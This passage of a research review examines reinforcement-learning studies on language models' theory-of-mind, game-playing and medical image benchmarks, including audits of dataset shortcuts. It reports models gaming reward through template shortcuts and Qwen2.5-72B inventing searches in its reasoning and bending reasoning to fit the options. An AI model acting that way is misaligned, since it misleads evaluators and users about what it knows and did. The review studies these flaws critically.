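| FANToM | 41.7 | 91.5 | 54.4 | 59.9 | 40.9 |
| ExploreToM | 37.1 | 14.5 | 85.1 | 60.0 | 43.2 |
| Hi-ToM and FANToM | 71.7 | 93.0 | 59.5 | 61.8 | 44.0 |
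| Hi-ToM and ExploreToM | 81.2 | 24.0 | 83.2 | 61.2 | 45.9 |
| FANToM and ExploreToM | 42.5 | 91.0 | 79.0 | 56.9 | 43.6 |
| All three | 81.2 | 92.0 | 81.1 | 59.4 | 41.8 |

Every model improved greatly on the collections it had trained on. On OpenToM, the seven models scored between 56.9% and 61.8%, compared with 59.2% for the untrained model with a step-by-step prompt. The test had about 600 questions, so each score has a standard error of about 2 points. These results are therefore consistent with no transfer.

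The best score on the list questions is 16 points higher than the untrained model's score when it answers directly. Asking the untrained model to think step by step closes most of that gap, leaving a difference of 2.9 points.

The model trained only on FANToM answered 91.5% of the two-answer questions correctly but did slightly worse than the untrained model on the lists. Part of its success may come from a change in which kind of answer it preferred. Random guessing would get about half of the two-answer questions right, but the untrained model got only 27%. Unless many of its answers were marked wrong for their format, it was systematically choosing the wrong answer, and reversing its choices would have scored 73%. However, Sarangi and Salam added factual and true-belief questions to the training data to discourage the model from learning such a simple rule.

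In the published version of the study, *Can Small LLMs Learn a Robust Theory of Mind via RLVR?*, Sarangi and Salam (2026) add that improvements on unseen tests appeared and disappeared unpredictably during training and didn't extend to other unseen tests. An experimenter who picked the point in training with the best score on one new test could therefore wrongly report that the gains transfer.

A similar gap appears with video. Hou, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Reality vs Counterfactual*, trained a model on first-person videos with a modified form of GRPO. The model gained 30 points on questions like those in training and no more than 6 on others. With ordinary GRPO, it gained less than 1 point, if anything, on the other questions.

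### Why the deepest questions became the easiest

Before training, the model did worse on questions about more deeply nested beliefs. With the step-by-step prompt, it scored 65.8% on first-order questions and 34.2% on fourth-order questions. After training on the first three orders, it scored 73.3% on first-order questions and 94.2% on fourth-order questions, which were not included in the training.

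Sarangi and Salam take the reversal as a sign that the model had found a pattern in the template stories that becomes more reliable as the nesting gets deeper. To investigate, they trained further models on 900 questions from particular orders:

| Orders in training | First-order test | Second-order test | Third-order test | Fourth-order test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.8 | 48.3 | 29.2 | 34.2 |
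| 1 | 75.0 | 56.7 | 38.3 | 27.5 |
| 2 | 41.7 | 67.5 | 76.7 | 70.8 |
| 3 | 43.3 | 59.2 | 70.0 | 72.5 |
| 4 | 35.0 | 52.5 | 73.3 | 85.8 |
| 1 and 2 | 75.8 | 75.8 | 68.9 | 62.5 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 73.3 | 77.5 | 86.7 | 94.2 |
| 1, 2, 3 and 4 | 63.3 | 71.7 | 85.8 | 94.2 |

The model trained only on fourth-order questions, such as what Gracie thinks William thinks Benjamin thinks Ella thinks, lost almost 31 points on first-order questions, such as what Ella thinks. Someone who can answer fourth-order questions should have no trouble with first-order ones.

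The shortcut that Zhong and colleagues found in Hi-ToM depends on which of the people named in the question left first. An even cruder habit would explain these scores quite well. Suppose the model always names the place where the object was when the first person left the room, without looking at whom the question mentions. In Hi-ToM's simplest stories, five people leave one at a time, and each has an even chance of moving the object before leaving. The habit is right on a first-order question if the question names that first person, as a fifth of them do, or if nobody moved the object between the two departures. Leaving aside conversations and objects that return to an earlier place, the habit's accuracy on first-order questions is

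$$\tfrac{1}{5}\left(1+\tfrac12+\tfrac14+\tfrac18+\tfrac1{16}\right)\approx 39\%$$

The same calculation gives 61% for the second order, 78% for the third and 90% for the fourth. The model trained on fourth-order questions scored 35.0%, 52.5%, 73.3% and 85.8% on the first to fourth orders. Many Hi-ToM stories are longer than the one in the calculation and include conversations, so the close match may be partly luck. But the calculation shows that a model could do very well on fourth-order questions while ignoring the names in them.

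Training on first-order questions alone seems to have encouraged the opposite mistake, following one person and ignoring the rest, since accuracy fell steadily with each added layer of belief. He et al. had seen something similar in GPT-4. About 60% of its fourth-order answers matched its first-order answer for the same story, whereas the correct answers match only 22% of the time.

Mixing the orders makes both habits fail often enough that the model has to use the names. The model trained on the first and second orders kept its first-order score and gained about 28 points on fourth-order questions. When training also included the third order, the model did as well on fourth-order questions as a model trained on them.

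Sarangi and Salam call this "hacking", which is a little harsh for the mixed runs. Those models may have learned the rule about who left first, which is a valid way to answer most nested questions in Hi-ToM but works only for stories built the same way. Conversations may also help explain why first-order questions remained hardest. If Emma privately tells Isabella where the pear is, Isabella's own belief may change, but what the others think she believes does not. A model can therefore ignore most private conversations when answering deeply nested questions, but not when answering shallow ones.

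### Searching datasets for shortcuts

Zhong and colleagues suspected that such results came from the training data, not reinforcement learning. They audited eight collections of belief questions. For each collection, they showed a language model a small sample with answers and asked it to propose shortcut rules. They then turned each rule into a simple program and ran it on other questions from the same collection. They counted a rule as a shortcut if it scored at least 20 percentage points higher than both random guessing and always giving the most common answer, and if the difference was statistically significant. They also measured how well superficial features, such as the length of an option or the words it shared with the story, predicted the right answer.

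Hi-ToM, ExploreToM, FANToM and ToMi failed the audit. The 99% rule for Hi-ToM's deepest questions was the most extreme case, but the other collections had simple rules too:

- In ExploreToM, questions about rooms make up 58% of the data, and naming the only or most prominent room is right 98% of the time. Naming the last container mentioned answers 72% of the rest, for an overall accuracy of 87%.
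- In ToMi, the last container is always right if the question contains "really" or "now", and the first container is right 98% of the time if it contains "beginning". These two rules reach 75% overall.
- In FANToM, answering "yes" to whether someone knows a fact is right 85% of the time if that person's name appears in the short version of the conversation.

Some of these rules work by design. A question about where an object really is checks whether the model followed the story, so its answer is the last container. The ToMi result therefore mainly shows that many ToMi questions aren't about beliefs. This is still a problem for training, because a model can earn most of the reward without learning anything about beliefs.

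Training on ExploreToM lowered the FANToM score from 27.0% to 14.5%. ExploreToM's rule about the last container may also explain this drop, because a model that has learned to report the latest state of affairs would get more false-belief questions wrong.

Zhong and colleagues confirmed that training on ExploreToM can lower scores on other tests. Reinforcement learning reduced their 7-billion-parameter model's score on Hi-ToM from 43.6% to 35.3%, similar to the fall from 44.4% to 37.1% that Sarangi and Salam found with the same base model. SFT on answers reduced the score of Zhong and colleagues' model to 34.2%, so the drop isn't specific to reinforcement learning.

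### Training on the datasets that passed

Four collections passed the audit: OpenToM, ToMATO (a set of dialogues), and two collections that combine text with video. Zhong and colleagues used them to compare three training methods: GRPO with written reasoning, GRPO with direct answers, and SFT on answers alone. They ran each experiment three times. The table's first- and second-order columns cover OpenToM's questions about locations and objects. Attitude questions ask whether a character feels positive, neutral or negative about an event.

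| Training of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | OpenToM, first-order | OpenToM, second-order | OpenToM, attitude | OpenToM, overall | ToMATO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.7 | 45.7 | 36.0 | 46.4 | 67.5 |
| SFT on answers | 95.0 | 77.3 | 65.0 | 83.1 | 87.9 |
| GRPO without reasoning | 92.7 | 79.0 | 36.0 | 78.7 | 87.1 |
| GRPO with reasoning | 95.0 | 87.7 | 76.0 | 89.1 | 90.0 |

Compared with SFT, reasoning made no difference on first-order questions but added 10.3 points on second-order ones. On ExploreToM, by contrast, the models did slightly better without reasoning. The result may also explain why Lu and colleagues found SFT as good as reinforcement learning, since both of their training collections failed the audit.

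GRPO with reasoning beat GRPO without it by 10.4 points on OpenToM and 2.9 on ToMATO, or about 7 on average. More than half of the OpenToM gap comes from the attitude questions, on which the model without reasoning learned nothing. Perhaps it gave the same attitude in nearly every rollout, which would leave GRPO with no differences to learn from. Without those questions, the OpenToM gap is 5.5 points, and GRPO without reasoning does about as well as SFT.

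The comparison with SFT has two weaknesses. Zhong and colleagues trained their SFT models at a tenth of the learning rate Lu and colleagues used, so better tuning might have narrowed the gap. Zhong and colleagues also left out SFT on written reasoning because it is expensive to collect. In the earlier medical experiment, that kind of SFT did as well as reinforcement learning or better, at least when the model had help finishing its answers.

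Oh and colleagues checked this independently, training and testing on separate questions from the same four benchmarks. Free-form reasoning with GRPO averaged 67.0% across five model sizes, against 66.7% for SFT on answers. Two of the benchmarks were Hi-ToM and ToMi, so shortcuts could explain part of why the scores are so close. But on OpenToM, GRPO did worse than SFT at every size except 7 billion parameters, where it beat SFT by 3.4 points.

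The difference probably comes from the questions. Oh and colleagues used only OpenToM's coarse location questions, which ask whether a character thinks an object is still in its original place. On these, Zhong and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter model gained 2.5 points over SFT. Its largest gain on location questions was on second-order questions about the object's exact location, with accuracy rising from 68% to 85%. A dataset without shortcuts may still contain many questions that need little written reasoning.

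### Which parts of the story the model uses

To explain why reasoning helped, Zhong and colleagues looked at attention, the weight a model gives to each part of the text when it writes the next token. In one story, Matthew loves bananas and wants them within easy reach, and Grant moves the banana away from him. The question is how Matthew feels about what Grant did, and the answer depends on both facts. The model trained to reason gave most of its attention to the sentences stating these facts. The untrained model's attention was more scattered, and the models trained without reasoning focused on irrelevant sentences near the end.

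For a broader test, three doctoral students marked the sentences needed to answer each of 100 questions. In 89% of cases, the three sentences that the trained model attended to most included all the marked ones, or three of them when more than three were marked. A comparison with the untrained model would make this figure more informative, since that model may also attend to many of these sentences. Attention to a sentence also doesn't prove that the model used it correctly.

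Changing the stories gives stronger evidence. GPT-5 made small edits that reversed the correct answer, such as replacing "like" with "dislike". On OpenToM, accuracy fell from 83.1% to 66.0% for SFT, but only from 89.1% to 81.2% for GRPO with reasoning. If $a$ is accuracy on the original stories and $b$ is accuracy on the edited ones, then among the questions a model first got right, the share it also gets right after the edit is at least

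$$\frac{a+b-1}{a}$$

This minimum is 59% for SFT and 79% for GRPO with reasoning. Many of the SFT model's correct answers may therefore have depended on something other than the decisive words.

The untrained model also did better when Zhong and colleagues gave it the trained model's reasoning with the final answer removed. Its score rose from 46.4% to 74.7% on OpenToM and from 67.5% to 82.0% on ToMATO. About half of the trained model's remaining errors came from confusing the people or objects in a question, for instance by treating a second-order question as a first-order one. In another 15% or so, the reasoning was right but the model chose the wrong option.

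### How far the tests were from the training data

The studies seem to disagree about whether the gains transfer, but they also define a new test differently. The table lists results for 7-billion-parameter models trained with reinforcement learning and written reasoning. The untrained scores are each study's own baseline, which for Sarangi and Salam is the score with the step-by-step prompt.

| Study | Training | Test | Main difference | Before | After |
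|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarangi and Salam | Hi-ToM, orders 1 to 3 | Hi-ToM, order 4 | Deeper nesting | 34.2 | 94.2 |
| Zhong and colleagues | OpenToM | OpenToM in a hospital, museum or airport | Setting | 46.3 | 88.2 |
| Zhong and colleagues | OpenToM, first-order | OpenToM, second-order | Deeper nesting | 45.7 | 74.3 |
| Lu and colleagues | Hi-ToM and ExploreToM | ToMi | Related script, shorter stories | 54.7 | 74.0 |
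| Sarangi and Salam | FANToM | FANToM lists | Type of answer | 43.0 | 40.9 |
| Sarangi and Salam | ExploreToM | OpenToM | New collection | 59.2 | 60.0 |
| Sarangi and Salam | ExploreToM | Hi-ToM | New collection | 44.4 | 37.1 |
| Zhong and colleagues | ExploreToM | Hi-ToM | New collection | 43.6 | 35.3 |
| Zhong and colleagues | OpenToM | ToMATO | New collection, dialogue | 67.5 | 70.4 |
| Zhong and colleagues | OpenToM | ExploreToM | New collection | 62.0 | 71.0 |

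All the gains of more than 10 points come from tests whose stories share a template, a source or a closely related script with the training data. Most of Zhong and colleagues' evidence for generalisation comes from such tests. Sarangi and Salam obtained an even larger gain on deeper questions and interpreted it as overfitting. Zhong and colleagues have better grounds for a favourable interpretation, because OpenToM passed their audit and second-order questions remained harder than first-order ones after training. But a model can learn the conventions of OpenToM's stories without learning about beliefs in general, and they acknowledge that the audit could have missed some shortcuts.

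The evidence for transfer to another collection is that reinforcement learning with reasoning raised the ToMATO score by 2.9 points and the ExploreToM score by 9.0. It clearly did better than SFT on OpenToM, which lowered the ToMATO score by 10.7 points and raised the ExploreToM score by only 1.5. The ExploreToM gain is hard to interpret because that test failed the audit and many of its questions need no reasoning about beliefs. The baseline may matter too, as it did for the FANToM lists. If the untrained model answered directly, some of the gain could come from reasoning before answering rather than from training. This seems unlikely for ExploreToM, where a step-by-step prompt lowered the score in Sarangi and Salam's tests, but it could account for the small gain on ToMATO.

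The choice of training data is still a plausible reason for the different results. Sarangi and Salam never trained on OpenToM, and all three of their training collections failed the audit. To see how much the data matters, researchers could train the same model separately on OpenToM and ExploreToM, then test both versions on ToMATO and the FANToM lists against a step-by-step baseline.

Both groups used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, so model size can't explain their disagreement, but it does limit how far the findings apply. De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026), in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, found that large commercial models trained to reason coped better with reworded belief tests than ordinary models. They attribute this to the models finding the right answer more reliably rather than to a new kind of reasoning about minds. On ToMATO, however, the reasoning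 models in *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* scored lower than their ordinary counterparts in every comparison. Qwen3-8B, for example, scored 64.8% in its reasoning mode and 70.5% in its ordinary mode.

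## Transfer to a different kind of task: economics to games, text to images

Training on one collection of belief questions barely improved scores on another, although both used short stories. Two papers from mid-2025 report transfer between less similar tasks. In one, a model trained on economics problems became better at playing games. In the other, models trained on written medical questions became better at answering questions about medical images.

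### Training on economics problems

*Reasoning Like an Economist* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, June 2025) presented Recon, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 1,800 economics problems. Its base model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, had already learned to reason at length by copying DeepSeek-R1.

About 1,350 of the 1,800 problems belong to categories from STEER, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions. In the other 450, the model must put events in order, judge whether one economic event implies another, or find an equilibrium in a table of payoffs. These were probably multiple-choice too, because the training prompt requires an option number and the option's full text.

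Training began with SFT on worked solutions from QwQ-32B. Zhou and colleagues kept only solutions that reached the official answer, which left 868. That is just 48% of the problems, a low rate for a strong model, so some answer keys may be wrong. They then ran GRPO on all 1,800 problems with this reward:

| Response | Reward |
|---|---|
| Right option number and exact text | +5 |
| Right option number, text not exact | +2 |
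| Wrong option | −3 |
| Invalid layout | −4 |
| No answer that the program can find | −5 |

Under GRPO, a response can earn a positive reward and still have a negative advantage. If seven of eight rollouts match the answer exactly and the eighth picks the right option but misquotes its text, the eighth has an advantage of −2.65. Training can then penalise a correct choice for its wording, as in the NVIDIA experiments.

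On 300 held-out problems from the same categories, the base model got 145 right (48.3%), the SFT model 179 (59.67%) and the final model 186. The paper gives the final score as 63.0%, but 186 out of 300 is 62.0%, so one of the figures is wrong.

Each score has a standard error of about 2.8 points, and the difference between two scores has a standard error of up to 4 points. The 11.3-point gain from SFT is well above that, but the further 2 or 3 points from GRPO are not. Testing both models on the same problems reduces the error somewhat. But if, for example, only one of the two models was right on 40 of the problems, chance alone would typically put one model about six ahead, and the GRPO model's actual lead is seven. Of the 41 additional correct answers, 34 came from SFT, and the other seven could be chance.

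Zhou and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning without SFT first. Training didn't fully converge, and they report no scores for it, so we can't tell from this experiment what the reward would have achieved alone.

### What an equilibrium is

Zhou and colleagues then had each model play games against a copy of itself and counted how often the two copies reached a Nash equilibrium, a combination of choices in which no player could do better by changing only their own.

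The ten games come from Hua, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Game-theoretic LLM*. In one, the Prisoner's Dilemma, the police question two suspects separately, and each can cooperate with the other by staying silent or defect by betraying them. The table gives their prison sentences in years:

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | A 1, B 1 | A 5, B 0 |
| A defects | A 0, B 5 | A 3, B 3 |

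If both suspects cooperate, either can cut their own sentence from one year to none by defecting, so mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium. If both defect, switching to cooperation would raise a suspect's sentence from three years to five, so mutual defection is the equilibrium, although both would be better off if both cooperated. Reaching equilibrium more often can therefore mean cooperating less.

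When players move in turn, the usual method is backward induction, which starts from the last move and works back. In a STEER question that Zhou and colleagues print, Alex can end a negotiation and earn about $31,700, or continue. If Alex continues, Taylor can stop and earn $47,400 or hand the decision back, after which every outcome pays Taylor $83,700 and Alex $99,000. Taylor will hand it back, so Alex should continue.

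Some training questions need less theory than their wording suggests. In the printed example, two firms repeatedly choose whether to compete or collude, with future profits discounted, and the model has to pick the strategies they can sustain. If the other firm colludes, a firm earns $98,183 by colluding and $77,043 by competing. If the other firm competes, it earns $56,331 by colluding and $43,335 by competing. Colluding earns more in both cases, so the model can find the right option without any theory of repeated games.

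### Playing games

Each model played each game 20 times. The table shows how many of those plays ended in equilibrium.

| Game | Base | After SFT | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 19 | 20 | 20 |
| Stag Hunt | 10 | 9 | 12 |
| Battle of the Sexes | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Wait-Go | 5 | 14 | 13 |
| Duopolistic Competition | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| **All simultaneous games** | **39%** | **47%** | **51%** |
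| Escalation | 19 | 17 | 20 |
| Monopoly | 19 | 18 | 19 |
| Hot-Cold | 13 | 18 | 19 |
| Draco | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| TriGame | 13 | 10 | 10 |
| **All sequential games** | **79%** | **78%** | **86%** |

The number of equilibria in the 200 plays rose from 118 to 125 after SFT and to 137 after GRPO. The difference between two models has a standard error of about seven plays, so the total gain of 19 is probably real for these games, but the contribution of each stage is unclear. GRPO seems to have added more than SFT, the reverse of the result on the 300 problems. GRPO's gains were spread over seven games. Most of SFT's gains came from Wait-Go and Hot-Cold, and after SFT the number of equilibria fell in five of the ten games.

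Zhou and colleagues conclude that training gave the model a general tendency to seek equilibria, but these games are fairly close to the training problems. The model had practised on 250 questions about backward induction and 200 about equilibria in payoff tables. In the games, as in training, it reads a description of payoffs and picks from a short list of options. The tendency is also uneven. The model didn't improve at the duopoly game, which most resembles the printed training question. In Battle of the Sexes, two players want to meet but prefer different venues, and any meeting is an equilibrium. Players who chose by tossing coins would meet half the time, but the final model's games ended in a meeting in only 4 plays out of 20.

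In the printed responses to Draco, the GRPO model names backward induction and works back from the end of the game, while the SFT model compares the payoffs more informally. Both choose the same first move, which leads to the best outcome for the player. One pair of responses isn't enough to show that GRPO changed how the model reasons.

GTBench is a harder test of transfer, in which each model played ten matches in each of ten games against GPT-4o-mini. The base model won 49% of its matches, the SFT model 53% and the GRPO model 56%. The GRPO model's 7-point gain over the base model could easily be luck, since the standard error on the difference is about 5.5 points. The largest gain was in Kuhn poker, a simple card game, where wins rose from three to seven out of ten.

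In nim, players take turns removing objects from piles, and a formula based on the sizes of the piles gives the winning move. The base, SFT and GRPO models all lost every match. Zhou and colleagues argue that nim depends on knowing this formula rather than on reasoning about incentives, so we shouldn't expect economics training to help. This argument doesn't explain why Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had no special training in reasoning, won seven of its ten matches. Nim is also a sequential game, which a player can solve by backward induction when the piles are small. Thirty straight losses suggest a more basic fault, such as illegal moves or a misreading of the rules, which the match records would confirm or rule out.

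### From written questions to images

*MedVLThinker* (August 2025) tested transfer from text to images. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-VL, a family of instruction-tuned models that can read images, separately on two sets of questions. One set contained written exam questions, mostly from MedQA and MedMCQA. The other, PMC-VQA, contained questions that GPT-3.5 wrote about figures in medical journals, based on their captions.

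They had the smallest model, with 3 billion parameters, answer each question 16 times and kept the questions it got right one to six times. This left 16,512 written questions and 115,456 with images. They call these medium difficulty, but a model guessing blindly on four-option questions would average four correct answers out of 16, and about 91% of the questions would pass the filter. The smallest model therefore probably did no better than guessing on many of the questions they kept.

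GRPO used eight rollouts per question, with a reward of +1 for a correct answer in the right layout and −1 for anything else. The SFT models instead copied worked reasoning from DeepSeek-R1 or, for images, GPT-4o. All six tests include images. The 7-billion-parameter model scored as follows (accuracy in %):

| Test | Base | GRPO, text only | GRPO, with images | SFT, text only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
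| PMC-VQA | 49.30 | 50.67 | 55.38 | 34.58 |
| MMMU, medical part | 52.94 | 56.86 | 55.29 | 46.86 |
| MedXpertQA, image part | 18.89 | 24.43 | 24.11 | 16.40 |
| PathVQA | 65.39 | 66.83 | 57.09 | 56.35 |
| SLAKE | 65.71 | 65.79 | 66.59 | 54.97 |
| VQA-RAD | 68.75 | 64.71 | 63.48 | 53.80 |
| Average | 53.50 | 54.88 | 53.66 | 43.83 |

Text-only GRPO raised the average score by 4.1 points for the 3-billion-parameter model, 1.4 for the 7-billion-parameter model and 2.9 for the 32-billion-parameter model. A small average gain at all three sizes is reasonable evidence that training on written questions can help with these tests. But on VQA-RAD, a set of radiology questions, the 7-billion-parameter model lost 4 points while the 3-billion-parameter model gained 9.

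The researchers were surprised that training on text beat training on images. They suspect the difference comes from data quality, since people wrote the text exam questions, while GPT-3.5 wrote the image questions and may have produced simplistic or wrong ones. This is plausible, but they didn't test it, for example by training on better image questions. The advantage of text also depends on a single test, PathVQA, which covers images of tissue. Without it, training on images comes out ahead by 0.5 points for the 7-billion-parameter model and by 1.1 points for the smallest. The better explanation may therefore be whatever made image training so harmful on PathVQA.

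In *MedVLThinker*, SFT on written reasoning lowered the average by almost 10 points. *X-Reasoner* reported the opposite with the same 7-billion-parameter model. SFT on written MedQA reasoning raised its score on medical image questions from 34.3% to 39.2%, while reinforcement learning on the same questions raised it only to 35.8%. *X-Reasoner* stopped endless responses and forced an answer, which may partly explain the difference, as *MedVLThinker* doesn't mention this step. The SFT settings in *MedVLThinker* are also uncertain, because the main text gives a learning rate ten times as high as the appendix does. Too high a rate could have damaged the model, so the poor result is weak evidence against SFT in general.

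### Does the model use the image?

A higher score on image questions doesn't require better use of the image. Zafar, Murali and Vashist (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, checked this by testing the released 7-billion-parameter models on 100 questions from each of four collections, with the images intact, altered or blank. A follow-up by Zafar, Murali and colleagues (2026), in *Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?*, added a test with no image at all. Accuracy was as follows:

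| Model | Real image | Altered image | Blank image | No image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 56.5% | 43.8% | 43.5% | 34.5% |
| GRPO, text only | 56.3% | 45.8% | 44.8% | 47.0% |
| GRPO, with images | 58.8% | 48.8% | 46.3% | 54.8% |

(The papers describe the altered images differently. The first says they came from other questions, and the second says the researchers scrambled the original, yet the scores are identical.)

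Text-only training had almost no effect on accuracy with real images. Accuracy without an image rose from 34.5% to 47.0%, but accuracy with a blank image rose by only about 1 point, which suggests that the model had not simply learned to answer from the wording alone. Perhaps the base model often declined to answer when the image was missing, and the trained model did so less because it had practised on thousands of questions without one.

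Zafar and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning weakens a model's use of images. Their evidence for text-only training is weak. On VQA-RAD, they treat a score of 51% with blank images as proof of textual shortcuts, but guessing would score about 50% on the yes-or-no questions common in that collection. On PathVQA, the text-trained model did 9 points better with altered images than with real ones, but the margin of error runs from 21 points better to 5 points worse. Their evidence for training with images is stronger. When the image changed, the base model changed its answer 48.2% of the time, compared with 39.8% after training, a drop of more than two standard errors.

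The original scores also show no gain on these four collections, with the 7-billion-parameter model averaging 62.3% before text-only training and 62.0% afterwards. All of its improvement came from MMMU and MedXpertQA, exams that demand a lot of medical knowledge. Practice on written exams could raise those scores without making the model better at reading images, especially as *RadImageNet-VQA* (2025) reports that models answer MMMU's medical questions noticeably better than chance with the images removed. On the image part of MedXpertQA, which has five options per question, the base model scored at chance, and training raised it to about 4 points above chance.

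Liu and colleagues have better evidence that training on text can improve answers to questions that need an image. They removed every question that a model answered correctly in all three attempts without its image, though this will have left some questions that a model could sometimes guess from the text. On the remaining questions in five general collections, their text-trained model beat the base model by 2.1 to 3.2 points. The text-trained model had also learned from 114,000 worked solutions before reinforcement learning on mathematics, so its gains can't be credited to multiple-choice rewards.

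### The missing comparisons

Recon and the MedVLThinker models improved most clearly on tasks that resemble their training questions, such as short games with listed payoffs and medical exams with pictures added. Neither paper compares this with training on an unrelated subject, which would show how much of the gain comes from economics or medicine and how much from general practice at reasoning. In the X-Reasoner experiments, reinforcement learning on written mathematics problems produced more than half the gain that written medical questions did on one set of medical image questions. Accuracy rose from 57.4% to 58.4% with mathematics and to 59.2% with medicine.

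Both papers also report only one training run for each method, which is a serious gap for games. *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models* (2026) reports repeated training runs, with different random seeds, on games given as payoff tables. Rewards from an automatic checker sometimes produced models that transferred well, but gave no stable advantage on average. Recon could be one of the luckier runs. Repeating its GRPO stage several times from the same SFT model would show whether the 12 extra equilibria come from the reward. For MedVLThinker, the most useful addition would be testing the models on MMMU and MedXpertQA with blank images, before and after training.

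## Changing the question format, and the effect on open-ended answers

Nearly all the tests so far gave the model options or a short list of possible answers. People usually ask a language model for a diagnosis, an explanation or a letter without giving it options. Developers have tried to address this difference by converting questions in both directions. Some remove the options from exam questions, so the model must answer in its own words. Others take tasks with no answer key, such as writing a story, and turn them into a choice between two finished answers.

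### Removing options to prevent guessing

In early 2025, two Chinese developers decided against training on multiple-choice questions in their original form. The Kimi Team left them out because, according to *Kimi k1.5*, they are easy to exploit. *Seed1.5-Thinking* (2025) reports that ByteDance's Seed team kept such questions but rewrote them as fill-in-the-blank or short-answer questions so that the model couldn't guess. The questions came from a collection of several hundred thousand competition problems, over 80% of them in mathematics.

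Rewriting makes answers harder to check, because two answers can mean the same thing but look different. A program that compares text would reject 524288 if the answer key has 2¹⁹. The Seed team therefore had a language model compare the answers. This checker agreed with human labels on 82.7% of 456 cases chosen for their difficulty. A version that reasons before deciding agreed on 99.3%, but used far more computation.

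Both teams were worried about guessing, but their decisions aren't evidence that the options do harm. To find that out, researchers need to train the same model on the same questions with and without options. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Multiple Choice*, did this with models that can read images. (They are a different team from AlphaMed's, and their paper appeared at CVPR, a computer-vision conference, in 2026.)

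### What the options give away

Liu and colleagues first looked for signs that finished models get help from the options. They took SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, and a version of it with images, and added five plausible wrong options to each question. If a model guesses blindly whenever it doesn't know the answer, its accuracy with six options should be

$$\text{Acc}_{\text{open}} + \frac{1-\text{Acc}_{\text{open}}}{6}$$

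where $\text{Acc}_{\text{open}}$ is its accuracy without options. A model that knows 40% of the answers should therefore reach 50%. The models they tested, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored well above this level.

This doesn't prove that the models were cheating, since people also recognise names and dates they can't recall. But a model's written reasoning can be misleading about where its answer came from. When Qwen2.5-72B was asked when South Dakota legislators introduced a resolution against their governor, it described a search it had invented and answered 18 February 2021, which was wrong. Given six dates, it chose the right one, 24 February 2022, but again invented a search, writing that news sources and the legislature's website confirmed the date.

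In another experiment, Liu and colleagues replaced the correct option with "none of the above" and studied the questions that a model had answered correctly before the change but got wrong after it. In 47% to 64% of these failures, depending on the model, the reasoning reached the right answer, but the model still picked one of the wrong options.

Sometimes the model's reasoning changed to fit the options. When a question about the materials used in a painting included egg tempera as an option, the model described a matte finish and delicate colours typical of egg tempera, but without that option it described the same painting as having the texture and detail of oil paint. This is a more serious problem for training, because rewarding the right letter would reinforce a description that the model had fitted to the options.

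### Rewriting the questions

Many multiple-choice questions don't work as open-ended questions if the options are simply deleted. "Which of the following statements is true?" makes no sense without the statements, and others have several good answers unless the options narrow them down. Liu and colleagues estimated that only 48.9% of a sample from MMLU-Pro and 44.1% of MMMU, a set of college-level questions with images, would still work without the options.

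Their method, ReVeL ("Rewrite and Verify by LLM"), therefore sorts the questions into four types. Simple rules pick out those with numerical answers, and a language model sorts the rest. Each type has its own instructions for rewriting the question and its own way of checking the answer.

| Type | Original question | Answer after rewriting | Checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | Efficiency and power of a refrigeration cycle | 4.87, 30.8 | Rule |
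| Keyword | Manufacturer of a car in a picture | BMW, or its full name | Rule |
| Short statement | What Goya was doing when he made a work | Working as court painter to the king of Spain | Language model |
| Separate statements | Which of five descriptions fits a car's behaviour | True, False, False, False, False | Rule |

Rules can check the answers to between 72% and 96% of the questions in each of the four benchmarks that Liu and colleagues rewrote. On 600 sampled responses, a system combining rules with a language model was right 98.5% of the time, compared with 97.3% for a language model that checked everything. The difference is about seven responses, so the combined system's main advantage is its lower cost.

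Rewriting a question can also give away information. The original question about Goya began "Goya created this work while" and offered political exile, military service and study in Rome as alternatives. The new version asks what professional position he held, which reveals that the answer is a job.

### How far scores fall without options

Liu and colleagues compared scores on the original and rewritten questions. The table shows the results for GPT-5, a leading model at the time, and for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, one of the models they later trained. EMMA covers physics and chemistry problems with images, and MME-RealWorld covers real-world scenes.

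| Test | GPT-5, options | GPT-5, rewritten | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, options | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMMA | 42.0% | 36.0% | 28.9% | 10.2% |
| MMMU | 79.2% | 59.5% | 51.9% | 31.9% |
| MME-RealWorld | 57.8% | 42.4% | 44.8% | 32.8% |
| MMLU-Pro | 84.6% | 67.6% | 49.1% | 39.0% |

Blind guessing explains only 3 points of GPT-5's 17-point drop on MMLU-Pro. If the model answered 67.6% of the questions correctly without guessing and picked at random from ten options on the rest, it would score about 71%. Ruling out wrong options and recognising the right one probably explain much of the remaining drop.

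Stricter marking also explains some of the drop in scores. When a question becomes a list of statements, the model must label every one correctly as true or false to get the mark. A model that labels each of five statements correctly 90% of the time, independently of the others, would get only 59% of such questions right. With the original options, it could pick the most plausible statement because exactly one was correct. In a further check on these true-or-false questions, the models marked more than one statement true in between 63% and 86% of their wrong answers. Half of the EMMA questions take this form, so Qwen's fall from 28.9% to 10.2% is a poor measure of how much the options had revealed about the answers.

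### Training with and without options

For the main comparison, Liu and colleagues used GRPO to train models on about 5,000 multiple-choice questions with images from the ViRL collection. They trained one copy of each model on the original questions and another on the rewritten ones. They trained two further copies with ViRL's existing open-ended questions added. The scores are averages over the four benchmarks.

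| Training | 3B: options | 3B: rewritten | 7B: options | 7B: rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.6% | 21.3% | 43.7% | 28.5% |
| Multiple choice | 40.5% | 19.7% | 47.8% | 24.7% |
| Multiple choice and existing open-ended questions | 41.8% | 21.8% | 47.8% | 29.5% |
| Rewritten questions | 40.7% | 28.0% | 46.8% | 34.0% |
| Rewritten and existing open-ended questions | 40.9% | 27.2% | 46.5% | 33.0% |

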